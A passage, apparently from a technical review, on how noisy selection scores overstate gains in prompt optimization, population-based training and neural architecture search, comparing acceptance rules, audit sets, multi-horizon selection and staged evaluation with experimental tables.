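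Those runs were exploratory, so the researchers then ran a pre-registered study, writing down the hypotheses and tests before the first run. It covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs for each selection-set size. In the exploratory runs, the four failures had come from the selection set, so a larger set also gave the model more varied examples to learn from. In the new study, the failures came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table gives average results in percentage points for the greedy rule, which accepts any positive gain. The labels 1.5B and 7B are model sizes in billions of parameters.

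| Model and task | Held-out gain with 16 / 64 / 256 items | Final gap with 16 / 64 / 256 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 |

The final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256 items. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings but not on Banking77 (p = 0.058).

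Banking77 is the clearest case of traits spreading without a real benefit. With a 16-item selection set, the selection score rose by an average of 12.5 points over a run, while held-out accuracy fell slightly. On TREC, held-out accuracy did improve, and a larger selection set increased the gain by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. GSM8K showed no clear benefit from a larger set (1.6 points, with a standard error of 2.2). A likely reason is that accurate scoring helps only when the proposals include something better to choose, and no rule or set size gained more than 3.1 points there.

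The gap between selection and held-out scores opened early. With 16 items, it averaged 7.6 points above the starting instruction's own gap in the first three generations and 13.6 points above it in the second half of the run. For changes accepted in the first generation, the theory predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points and the observed average was 9.1, although the predictions were off by 4 to 6 points in some settings. For changes accepted later, against an already selected incumbent, selection scores overstated the gains by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 expected with a fresh selection set. This fits the lock-in idea, in which an incumbent's lucky answers make it harder to beat, but the experiment did not isolate that cause.

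Even with the larger set, acceptance did not reliably show that a particular change helped. Across the four settings, 19 of the 69 changes accepted with 16 items lowered held-out accuracy, as did 49 of the 150 accepted with 256. The larger set mainly made the harm smaller. With 16 items, 19% of accepted changes lowered accuracy by at least 1.8 points, compared with 11% with 256. Some of the changes that appeared mildly harmful were probably neutral, because 600 items are too few to reliably distinguish an effect of a point or two from zero.

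Hu and Tang also tried a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. When the search started from a one-sentence instruction, the model gained 37 to 39 points on TREC, nearly all from the first rewrite. They then restarted the search from an instruction that the model had already improved. With 16 selection items, the apparent gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while the held-out scores changed by −1.5 and 0.2. With 256 items, the apparent gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. These are averages over eight runs. Hu and Tang added four of them after seeing the first four, so the significance tests are only exploratory. Still, many teams start from a system that already works well, and here nearly all of the apparent gain with 16 items was absent from the held-out scores.

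### Two prompt optimizers

The loop in these experiments keeps a single incumbent. GEPA, a widely available prompt optimizer, is closer to the population methods because it keeps a pool of programs, rewrites their instructions in response to failures, and returns the program with the best validation score. MIPROv2 instead generates a fixed set of instructions and uses a statistical model to decide which to try next. Hu and Tang ran both on Qwen3.5-4B, used a 27-billion-parameter model to write the proposals, and scored the results on the same 600 held-out items. Each figure below is an average over five runs. "Apparent" means the gain on the validation set, which both optimizers use for selection.

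| Optimizer, start and task | 16 items: apparent / held-out | 256 items: apparent / held-out |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA, one sentence, TREC | 45.0 / 18.5 | 17.0 / 19.0 |
| GEPA, one sentence, Banking77 | 22.5 / 3.7 | 4.5 / 0.8 |
| GEPA, strong program, TREC | 25.0 / 1.6 | 3.0 / 0.8 |
| GEPA, strong program, Banking77 | 25.0 / 4.1 | 3.7 / 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence, TREC | 11.2 / 5.8 | 12.1 / 11.4 |
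| MIPROv2, one sentence, Banking77 | 5.0 / −1.6 | 2.5 / 0.1 |

GEPA's real gains did not grow with the validation set. The budget was a fixed number of scored answers, so smaller sets allowed a wider search. In the runs that started from one sentence, GEPA collected 91 programs with 16 items and 9 with 256. Many rough comparisons led to programs as good as those from a few accurate ones, much as sixteen noisily scored candidates matched four accurately scored ones in the earlier calculation. The small set's only disadvantage was that its scores were a poor measure of progress. MIPROv2 had almost the same instructions to choose from in both conditions, so the conditions differed mainly in how accurately the instructions were scored. On TREC, the larger set nearly doubled MIPROv2's held-out gain and did better in all five runs, but it required sixteen times as much evaluation.

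These results apply to the validation scores that a user sees while the optimizer runs. They do not cast doubt on GEPA's published gains, which come from separate test sets. The experiments covered only instructions, not code or multi-step agent tasks.

Noise can also make a search pass over its best candidate. On TREC with 16 items, after 1,000 scored answers, the program that GEPA returned was 4.9 points worse on held-out items than the best program Hu and Tang checked in its pool. Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, studied the equivalent gap on MLE-bench, a benchmark where agents compete in past machine-learning competitions. Such an agent tries many solutions and submits the one with the best validation score, which may not be the one that would do best on the hidden test. The best held-out score in a pool is also subject to the winner's curse,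 because it is the maximum of several noisy scores, so these gaps somewhat overstate what a perfect choice would have gained.

### The dispute over acceptance rules

A stricter rule seems an obvious remedy for the many useless changes that the greedy rule accepts. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares the greedy rule to a researcher who tests hundreds of hypotheses on one dataset and keeps whatever looks good. The paper proposes replacing the rule with a test that works like a series of bets.

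1. The software runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same question. If both are right or both are wrong, it moves on.
2. Otherwise the candidate has either won or lost the question. The software starts with a wealth of 1 and always stakes half of it on a win, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
3. It accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the questions run out first.

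If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, wins are no more likely than losses, and the expected wealth never rises above 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 to at most 1 in 20. More generally, a threshold of 1/α keeps the chance of a false acceptance at or below α. The bound covers the whole series of bets, so the software can stop at any time. Statisticians call such a test "anytime-valid". An ordinary significance test requires the number of questions to be fixed in advance.

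Eight wins in a row are enough to pass, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. After a single loss the candidate needs ten wins. This makes the test hard to pass with a small selection set, and some real improvements will usually fail however many questions there are. If a candidate wins a fraction p of the questions on which the two differ, the logarithm of the wealth changes on average by

p ln 1.5 + (1 − p) ln 0.5

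per bet, which is positive only when p is above 63%. Suppose a rewrite fixes 12% of all answers and spoils 8%. It raises accuracy by 4 points, but it wins only 60% of the differing questions, so its wealth tends towards zero and it can pass only through an early lucky streak. Smaller stakes would allow the test to detect such gains, though more slowly.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen models that evolved their own prompts, using 40 reused questions for selection and 120 others for auditing. One experiment planted a harmful sentence in the starting prompt, so that deleting it would bring a large gain. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the greedy rule accepted 3.4 edits per run, and 42% of them brought no gain on the audit questions. PACE accepted only the deletion, and both rules gained 57 points. With a 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and the greedy rule 54, but the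 greedy results varied so much over the five runs that the difference may be chance. In a second experiment, no large gain was available and the models' answers varied randomly. The greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, most of which brought no gain on the audit questions, and the smallest model lost about 5 points. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run, and accuracy stayed near its starting level. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did about as well as PACE in both experiments.

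In their pre-registered study, Hu and Tang tested three other rules: McNemar's paired test, a Bayesian threshold set from pilot runs, and a rule that chose the best candidate on half of the selection set and confirmed it on the other half. None improved the results of whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule finished an average of 2.1 points below the greedy rule and the confirmation rule 1.6 points below, though neither difference was statistically clear. McNemar's test reduced the gain on TREC by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 points for the larger one.

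They ran the published version of PACE only on isolated decisions with fresh questions. With 16 questions, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average PACE decision raised it by 0.02 because the test accepted almost no changes. They also did a few exploratory runs with a related betting test that adjusted its stakes. On TREC with 16 items, this test accepted no changes in three runs, while the greedy rule gained 15.8 points. With 64 items, the two gained similar amounts, 16.0 and 17.8 points. On Banking77, the betting test again accepted no changes, which worked better because the greedy runs lost accuracy. That loss largely disappeared in the pre-registered runs.

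The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. With 64 items in the pre-registered study, 34 of the 111 changes accepted by the greedy rule lowered held-out accuracy, compared with 5 of the 28 accepted by McNemar's test. Strict tests therefore reduce bad acceptances, but whether this produces a better final system depends on the improvements available. In ZayxShawn's first experiment, one improvement was large enough that both PACE and the ordinary paired test found it in every run. In the second, almost any acceptance was a mistake. The caution of these two tests therefore did no harm in either experiment. A more conservative procedure, designed to limit the share of false acceptances over a long series of tests, sometimes missed even the large improvement. The TREC runs improved through several moderate steps, and a strict test on a few questions missed many of them. When ZayxShawn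 planted a milder handicap, leaving about 18 points to gain, the greedy rule gained all 18 and PACE gained 14.

ZayxShawn's system proposed one edit per round, whereas Hu and Tang tested the best of four, which invalidates a test's stated error rate. Hu and Tang also scored each instruction once per question and reused the result, so an incumbent with a lucky score kept it, which may have blocked later changes. When answers vary randomly, edits can score higher by chance in every round, which may be why the greedy rule accepted so many more of them in ZayxShawn's second experiment. The greedy rule may therefore be good enough for an engineer who only wants a good final model, but a claim that a particular edit helped is stronger if the edit passed a strict test.

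All of these rules compare averages, so they can accept a change that raises the average but breaks something that used to work. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, propose a gate for lessons that an agent writes into its own memory. The agent adopts a lesson temporarily and attempts three groups of tasks: some where the lesson should help, some designed to expose cases where it applies too broadly, and some that the agent could already do. It keeps the lesson only if its performance improves enough on the first group and drops little on the other two. They report that 3.6% of the lessons kept were harmful. However, the system must assemble a new set of checkable tasks for every lesson.

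### Estimating performance after the search

Teams also need to report how well a finished search performed. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called SIREN. It randomly splits a pool of questions that the search did not use into two halves, then scores every prompt or program on the search's final shortlist on the first half. Each candidate receives a weight proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is its score and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scorers. SIREN then averages the candidates' scores on the second half using these weights, and repeats the procedure over ten random splits. Its confidence intervals account for each question's effect on both the weights and the final scores.

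The smooth weights are meant to make the intervals more reliable. When two candidates are nearly tied, a tiny change in the scores can switch the winner. In simulations of near ties, the intervals contained the true value 89.8% of the time when the method picked a single winner, and 93.7% to 96.0% of the time when it used smooth weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on maths and law questions with eleven models, two search methods and four budgets, for a total of 176 cases. The highest score in the shortlist exceeded their reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, while SIREN's estimate stayed within 0.2 points of it. In 109 cases, the highest score led to the same conclusion as the reference value about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt, compared with 167 for SIREN.

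This comparison favours SIREN because the reference value applies SIREN's own weighting rule. In the experiments τ was 1 and scores ran from 0 to 1, so a candidate with 35% accuracy got only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 25%. The reference is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, and a team that deploys the top candidate may do better than the reference. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the differences from the reference combine estimation errors with differences between the rules. Another of their baselines helps to separate the two by picking a single winner on one half of the pool, scoring it on the other half, and averaging over ten splits. Its results were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the highest-score figures in all four groups of cases, which gives a rough estimate of the winner's curse from the last choice alone. The effect is smaller than GEPA's because the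 search had never used these questions, so the scores on them carried no error accumulated over earlier generations.

### What the remedies cost

Scoring each candidate several times reduces the effect of luck on its score. McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, used an evolutionary search to design pipelines in which small language models write a program, run it, and repair it. The search scored each of twenty pipelines once per generation on 25 of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. The winner of one search solved 22 of its 25 problems (88%) but averaged 57% over five runs on the full benchmark. The winner of another solved 21 (84%) and averaged 60%, so the search scores put the two in the wrong order. Luck may not explain the whole drop, because the samples of 25 may have been easier than the rest. The full benchmark also included the problems used in the search,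 so the lower figures are not strictly held-out scores.

McAndrews separately reports that single runs on the full benchmark overstated results by a relative 5% to 7%, or between 5 and 8 problems out of 164. This estimate comes from comparing single runs of four systems with their five-run averages. Three of the systems were hand-built, so evolutionary selection cannot explain their drops. All four single runs scored about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations above the later averages, whereas unselected runs should fall on both sides. Informal choice among early runs, or a change in conditions, may have contributed. The figures are good evidence that scoring was noisy but weak evidence of how much the search itself inflated scores.

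McAndrews recommends averaging three to five runs per candidate, or removing the randomness from the models' answers. Averaging has a limit, because repeated runs use the same problems. If B is the variance between problems in a candidate's chance of success and W is the variance between runs on the same problem, then a score from n problems with r runs each has variance

(B + W/r)/n.

Suppose a pipeline solves 60% of problems, so that B + W = 0.24, and that B and W are equal. One run on 25 problems has a standard error of 9.8 points. Five runs on the same problems reduce it to 7.6 points, while one run on 125 different problems takes the same number of attempts and reduces it to 4.4 points. Repeated scoring is therefore mainly useful when a team has run out of new problems.

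Rotating the items prevents a search from fitting one small set. In genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutating and recombining code, researchers often score each generation on a new random sample of test cases and use the saved computation for a longer search. Boldi, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming*, found that sampling could significantly improve success on six programming problems under three common selection methods besides the one tested in earlier work. A random sample may omit an important edge case, so their alternative first runs a small part of the population on every case. It then fills the sample with cases that different programs solve, because cases solved by the same programs are nearly redundant. This beat random sampling when the selection method also preserved variety in the population.

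Rotation did worse in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. With 64 new TREC questions in every generation, the greedy rule accepted twice as many changes, and the held-out gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The comparison was exploratory, with three runs per condition, so the result may not hold elsewhere. It fits the theory, since when most proposals are harmful, each generation's new sample is another chance for one of them to beat the single incumbent by luck. Rotation also makes scores from different generations hard to compare, because some samples are easier than others.

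Staged re-evaluation scores every candidate on a few items, then uses most of the budget to test the leaders on more. GEPA, for example, tries a proposal on a small batch before the full validation set. The second stage corrects for selection bias in the first only if it uses new items. Hu and Tang's confirmation rule did this within each generation by using separate halves of the items for the two stages. With 16 items, 5 of its 31 accepted changes lowered held-out accuracy, compared with 19 of 69 for the greedy rule. But each half had just eight items, and the rule reused the same halves in every generation, so the final gap between selection and held-out scores was still 10 to 18 points.

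Using an untouched audit set is the least resource-intensive way to correct the reported gain. The team sets some items aside, runs the search, and then scores only the starting and current versions on those items. Hu and Tang tested this on 151 runs with 16 selection items, where the true gain averaged 6.2 points. The table compares each estimate with the gain on 300 other held-out items. The last column gives the root-mean-square error, the typical size of an error in a single run.

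| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection score | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Selection score, shrunk by formula | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 16 items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 64 items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit with 128 items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The second row uses the winner's curse formula to shrink each accepted gain, with the noise estimated from the run's own records. This requires no extra evaluation and is about right on average, but within individual settings the estimates were biased by between −8.5 and +5.8 points, since the formula cannot correct errors that all the candidates share. A 64-item audit adds about a tenth to the search's compute and removes the average bias. It can show that a reported 25-point gain is nearly all luck, but with a typical error of about 6 points it cannot distinguish a real gain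 of 6 points from none. Resolving gains of a few points takes a few hundred items. The audit set also has to stay out of the search. If a team sees a poor audit result, changes the system and audits it again on the same items, those items have become a selection set.

### Flaws that the held-out items share

Even a very large held-out set measures performance only under the benchmark's own questions and scoring rules. In Hu and Tang's TREC experiments, the scorer read the first line of the answer if it was a valid label and otherwise took the last label mentioned. A handwritten instruction that defined all 50 labels raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 10.5% to 11.3%. The best evolved instructions, which described broad categories, gave worked examples, and restricted the answer format, raised it far more. Part of that gain may come from answers that were easier for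 the scorer to read, and the held-out set cannot show how much because it uses the same scorer. The gain is a real improvement for a user who needs answers in that format, but only partly one if the intended task is to understand questions.

Overlap between the sets is another problem. Hu and Tang separated their items by identification number, and later found that 12 of the 600 held-out TREC questions had exact copies among the remaining items. Removing those 12 barely changed the main results. But a search for exact copies would miss paraphrases and would not reveal whether Qwen had seen the questions during its original training.

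Wrong answer keys are harder to detect from scores. Suppose the people who labelled a benchmark consistently put one kind of question in the wrong category. An instruction that copies their mistake will score higher, by the same amount on average, on both the selection set and any held-out set from that benchmark. To find the error, someone would have to relabel a sample of the questions without seeing the original key.

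## Experiments on short horizons, small proxies and fast learners

Even with fresh questions and a correct answer key, a test measures only the model it is run on. When a search saves compute by testing models early in training or at a small size, models with a trait that speeds up early learning will score well on any set of questions, including held-out ones, whether or not the trait improves the finished model.

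### Why a lower learning rate pays at once

The best-studied case is the learning rate in PBT. Each training step uses a small random batch of data, so the direction of each step is partly noise. Some directions in the space of weights are steep, meaning that a small change alters the loss (the error that training reduces) a great deal, and others are shallow. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, analysed this with a simple model in which the expected loss is

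L = ½ Σ hᵢ(θᵢ² + σᵢ²).

Here θᵢ is a weight's distance from its best value, hᵢ is the steepness in that direction, and σᵢ² measures the noise. In steep directions, a high learning rate keeps the weights bouncing around their best values, and a lower rate reduces the bouncing within a few steps. In shallow directions, the weights are still far from their best values, and a lower rate slows their approach.

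Suppose a network has one steep weight (h = 1, σ² = 1) and one shallow weight (h = 0.01, no noise). It has trained at a rate of 0.5 until the steep weight only fluctuates around its best value, while the shallow weight is still 10 units from its own. The software makes two copies and trains one at 0.5 and the other at 0.05. The table gives the expected loss, excluding the constant part that no choice of weights can remove. Both copies start with a loss of 0.67.

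| Training after the split | Copy at 0.5 | Copy at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 300 steps | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 300 steps, then 20 more at 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.38 |

Software that compares the copies after 20 steps will keep the lower rate, although the higher one leads to a much better network. Mutation cannot easily undo the mistake, because raising the rate again brings the bouncing back within a few steps, while the benefit in the shallow direction appears long after the next comparison.

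Wu and colleagues ran a version with 1,000 weights for 250 steps. They chose one schedule of learning rates and momentum (a setting that carries over part of each previous step) to minimise the final loss, and it reached 4.25. A schedule that minimised the next step's loss each time ended at 63.86, worse than the best fixed settings, which reached 42.19. When they removed the noise, the one-step schedule matched the best one. The bias also disappears if all directions are equally steep and equally noisy, but real networks rarely meet either condition.

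Wu and colleagues then tuned learning-rate schedules for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned for a 100-step horizon had a training loss more than a thousand times that of the schedule tuned for 20,000 steps. The differences in classification error were smaller, though even a 1,000-step horizon produced noticeably worse test error than the longer ones. They adjusted the schedules by gradient descent, without a population, and gave the tuning ample time. The short-horizon score is therefore the cause of the poor schedules, and a better search method would only find them more reliably.

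### PBT's early decay and the FIRE remedy

Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, found the same bias in PBT when they trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photos. A well-known hand-designed schedule raises the learning rate over the first five passes through the data, holds it steady, and cuts it to a tenth after the 30th, 60th and 80th passes. PBT, which compared its networks about every two passes, lowered the rate from the start.

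The proposed remedy, FIRE PBT, scores some networks by how fast they improve when trained with another network's hyperparameters. It divides the workers into several sub-populations and a group of evaluators.

1. The first sub-population runs ordinary PBT, with current validation accuracy as its fitness. Its learning rates soon fall.
2. An evaluator copies the weights of a network from the second sub-population and the hyperparameters of the best network in the first. It trains with this combination and records the accuracy as it goes.
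3. The software compares the evaluators' curves in pairs. It lines up each pair at the point where both reach the same accuracy, then takes the difference between their best scores over an equal number of further steps. A network's fitness is the sum of its differences from all the others.
4. If an evaluator improves significantly faster than the first-population network whose hyperparameters it borrowed, that network takes over the evaluator's weights.
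5. Further sub-populations work the same way, each feeding the one below it. The final network has therefore trained under the hyperparameters of each sub-population in turn.

In the two-weight example, the copy that keeps a learning rate of 0.5 has the higher loss after 20 steps. But if both copies then train for another 20 steps at a rate of 0.05, its loss falls to 0.43, while the other copy's falls only to 0.50. The evaluators test networks with high learning rates this way. Wu and colleagues saw a similar reversal in their 1,000-weight problem, where adding 50 steps of decaying rates before scoring made higher initial rates look better.

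The ImageNet experiments used 10,000 images from the training data for selection and the 50,000 official validation images as a test set. Dalibard and Jaderberg ran five searches for each method. They also trained a network from scratch under the winning schedule, which removes any advantage from lucky inherited weights. For the hand-made schedule, the search used 50 workers to try different overall scales for the learning rate. All figures are average accuracies in per cent.

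| Method (workers) | Best selection score | Same network on test | New network, same schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made schedule (50) | 80.5 | 76.0 | 76.6 |
| PBT (50) | 75.8 | 70.9 | 71.7 |
| FIRE PBT (22) | 80.1 | 76.2 | 76.0 |
| FIRE PBT (50) | 80.6 | 76.1 | 76.5 |

PBT's early decay lowered its score by about five points. Checking PBT alone on held-out images would not have revealed the problem, because scores dropped by between 3.9 and 4.9 points from selection to test for every method, and PBT's was hardly more inflated than the others. Extra compute does not explain the recovery, since FIRE PBT with 22 workers beat PBT with 50. But FIRE PBT only matched a schedule that people had already worked out for this task.

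Dalibard and Jaderberg also trained simulated robots by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. On the Ant and Humanoid tasks, with three runs per method, FIRE PBT learned faster and reached higher final performance than PBT and random search. It still relies on a proxy. Its central assumption is that of two networks with equal performance and similar hyperparameters, the one improving faster will end up better. A network that improves slowly for a long time before a late jump would violate this assumption. Bai and Cheng (2024), in *Generalized Population-Based Training for Hyperparameter Optimization in Reinforcement Learning*, call agents that PBT discards too soon "late bloomers". Their method compares agents in random pairs, which keeps more of the weaker ones, but current performance still determines which agent wins each comparison.

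PBT sometimes raises the learning rate before lowering it. Li, Dalibard and colleagues (2019) used PBT to train WaveNet, a model that generates speech, in *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training*. With a population of 20, the best schedule raised the learning rate to 0.00046 over the first 5,000 steps and then lowered it to 0.00029. This fits the theory, because a network still far from a good solution gains more from large steps than it loses to noise. Greedy selection becomes harmful later, when reducing the noise is the quickest way to improve.

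### Selecting at several horizons

Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, object that FIRE PBT's assumption is strong and propose measuring long-term performance directly. In PBT, the number of training steps between selection rounds sets the horizon. Frequent rounds favour quick gains, but rare rounds leave poor agents running longer and adapt the hyperparameters more slowly. Their method, MF-PBT, runs four groups of eight agents in parallel, with selection every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively.

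When a group selects, its two worst agents copy its two best, as in ordinary PBT. The next two worst are compared with the best agents from the other groups, and copy from them if those outsiders are stronger. If the outsider comes from a slower group, the agent copies both its weights and its hyperparameters, since a fast group that has fallen behind a slow one has probably been selecting for short-term gains. If the outsider comes from a faster group, the agent copies only its weights and takes hyperparameters from the best agent in its own group. Slow groups can therefore use weights produced by a learning rate that succeeded through quick gains, without adopting the learning rate itself.

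Doulazmi and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots in Brax, a physics simulator. All three methods in the table below used 32 agents and searched over the learning rate and a setting that encourages random exploration. Random search drew these two values once for each agent and never changed them or copied anything between agents. The table shows the best agent's reward after 50 million and 1 billion steps, averaged over the middle half of seven runs.

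| Robot | Random search: 50M / 1B | PBT: 50M / 1B | MF-PBT: 50M / 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 / 17,713 | 8,348 / 16,171 | 9,266 / 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 / 2,498 | 2,542 / 2,519 | 2,579 / 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 / 9,050 | 6,820 / 7,900 | 7,115 / 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 / 5,503 | 4,914 / 5,143 | 5,154 / 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 / 7,005 | 3,822 / 3,870 | 3,852 / 9,545 |

The clearest reversal was on Walker2D. PBT led random search by about 500 points after 50 million steps, then gained almost nothing over the next 950 million while random search more than doubled its score. An experimenter who stopped at 50 million steps, the simulator's default for most of these robots, would have recommended PBT. By 1 billion steps, PBT trailed random search on every robot except Hopper, where the two were about level.

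Other changes to PBT did not remove the problem. PB2, a variant that picks new hyperparameters with a statistical model, also fell behind random search in the long run. Increasing the population to 80 agents helped greatly on Hopper but not enough on Walker2D, and on Humanoid PBT did worse with 64 agents than with 32. Selecting less often helped, but the best interval was 50 million steps on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah, which a team could not have known in advance. When Doulazmi and colleagues let fast groups pass on their hyperparameters along with their weights, performance fell, which supports their explanation that greedy learning rates had been spreading by inheritance.

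One PBT run on Humanoid stopped improving after 340 million steps, by which point its learning rate had collapsed. Humanoid has local optima, such as running on one leg, that an agent can leave only by getting worse for a while. MF-PBT's best schedule on Humanoid raised the learning rate briefly, lowered it slowly for most of the run, and cut it sharply near the end, much as hand-made schedules do.

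Even the slowest group selects after 50 million steps, a twentieth of the run, so a trait that needs 200 million steps to improve performance could still be eliminated. No one has settled which remedy is better. Doulazmi and colleagues left FIRE PBT out of their comparison because it has no public code and its ImageNet experiment was too expensive to repeat.

### Fast learners in architecture search

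Researchers had met the same problem in neural architecture search, which looks for a good arrangement of a network's layers and connections. Many of these methods search for a small block, called a cell, and stack copies of it to make the network. *SGAS* (2019) describes the common shortcut of searching with a lightweight model on a small dataset, then building the selected design at full size and training it from scratch on the target data.

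In *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, Shu, Wang and Cai (2019) noticed that cells from five popular searches tended to be wide and shallow, with most internal nodes connected directly to the cell's inputs instead of to one another. The searches had scored candidates after little training, so the researchers suspected that these cells won because they learned fast. To test this, they kept each cell's operations, rewired the connections at random, and trained the rewired cells. The original cells learned faster and more steadily than the rewired ones. Randomising the operations while keeping the connections hardly changed the speed, so the wiring was responsible.

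Their mathematical analysis of a simplified cell suggests why. In a deep chain, the gradient for one layer is multiplied by the weights of the others, which can make the loss surface much rougher and the gradients noisier. A wide, shallow cell avoids most of this multiplication.

Fast learning did not reliably produce a better network. After full training, some randomly rewired cells beat the original cell for every architecture except AmoebaNet. Shu and colleagues also rewired all five published cells to be as wide and shallow as possible and compared their errors before and after.

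| Dataset | Cells with lower error after rewiring | Change in error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 5 | −0.19 to +0.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 of 5 | −0.63 to −0.20 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0 of 5 | +0.17 to +0.94 |

The changes on CIFAR-10 are too small to mean much, because an error rate near 2.7% on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.16 points. The changes were consistent within each of the other two datasets but went in opposite directions. Wide, shallow cells remained competitive throughout. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that these cells succeeded in the searches because they learn fast, but no evidence that being wide and shallow is harmful in general.

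When workers run independently, a network on a faster machine completes more steps and may win for that reason alone. Hyperparameters that make each step quicker can give the same advantage. Li and colleagues therefore let a network compete only with others from its own generation or earlier ones. This worked better on WaveNet than allowing opponents from later generations.

#### Borrowed weights and random search

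Weight sharing greatly reduced the compute needed for architecture search. The method trains one large network that contains every candidate, then scores each candidate using the shared weights. This can favour architectures that suit the shared weights over those that would perform best with weights of their own. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) found that the shared-weight ranking was related to the true ranking but varied a lot between runs, and that its top architecture typically came 15th to 19th in the true ranking.

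Part of the mismatch came from a fixable measurement error. These networks store running averages of their internal signals, and averages collected across the whole large network are wrong for any single candidate. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) recomputed them for each candidate before scoring it, and the mean correlation with the true ranking rose by 270%. Earlier papers with poor correlations did not describe this step, so they may have omitted it.

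Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested how much elaborate searches had achieved by sampling architectures at random and stopping the training of poor ones early. They used about as much compute as DARTS, a leading method. Their best image classifier had an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, compared with a published 2.89% for another search method, ENAS. On a language task, their perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 56.4, compared with 56.3 for ENAS. DARTS still did better, but when random search also used weight sharing, it was comparable to DARTS on images and set a new record on the language task.

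The quality of ENAS's winners is not enough evidence that a trait they share is useful, because architectures chosen at random from the same search space did about as well. Random search can still have the horizon problem, since Li and Talwalkar's versions used early stopping or shared weights, either of which can favour fast learners. Li and Talwalkar also found that none of 12 recent papers at major conferences supplied everything needed to reproduce its search exactly, which made it hard to check whether a repeated search would favour the same traits.

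Later researchers checked their shortcuts more directly. NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201 record how large collections of architectures perform after training, so researchers can compare a shortcut's ranking with the recorded one. On NAS-Bench-201, *RANK-NOSH* (2021) found that the rank correlation between partly and fully trained networks reached 0.6 after a few epochs (passes through the data) and rose steadily from there. Its search therefore trains candidates in stages, giving more epochs to those that survive. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025) scores each architecture in about two seconds without training it, and uses rank correlation to assess how reliable such scores are.

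### Ageing and staged tasks

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018), by Esteban Real and colleagues, changed evolutionary search to remove architectures by age instead of by score. Under score-based removal, an architecture that got one lucky training run could stay in the population indefinitely and leave many descendants. Under age-based removal, it is soon gone, and its design survives only through children, which are trained from scratch and scored on their own runs. If a mediocre design has a 5% chance of a score good enough to be copied, the chance of five such scores in a row is about 3 in 10 million. PBT lacks this check because its copies inherit trained weights, including any effects of luck.

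Ageing corrects for luck in training but not for a biased test, because a fast learner will do well each time if every retraining is equally short. The search that produced AmoebaNet used ageing, but according to Shu and colleagues it trained candidates for only a few epochs, and AmoebaNet's cell was also fairly wide.

Staged tasks address the bias by making the test more like the intended use. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), by Chen and colleagues, searched for programs that update a network's weights during training. The search scored programs on small tasks, and many that did well on those did not do well on large ones. The researchers therefore tested the promising programs on progressively larger tasks, which *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) lists as "funnel selection", and removed unnecessary code from the survivors. The result was Lion, which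 moves every weight by the same amount, in a direction set only by the sign of a running average of gradients. Google has used Lion in a production system for search advertising.

Lion's advantage grows with batch size, so a small-batch proxy would underestimate it. The later stages of a funnel can correct the opposite error by eliminating programs that do well only on small tasks, but they cannot recover a program that the first stage rejected.

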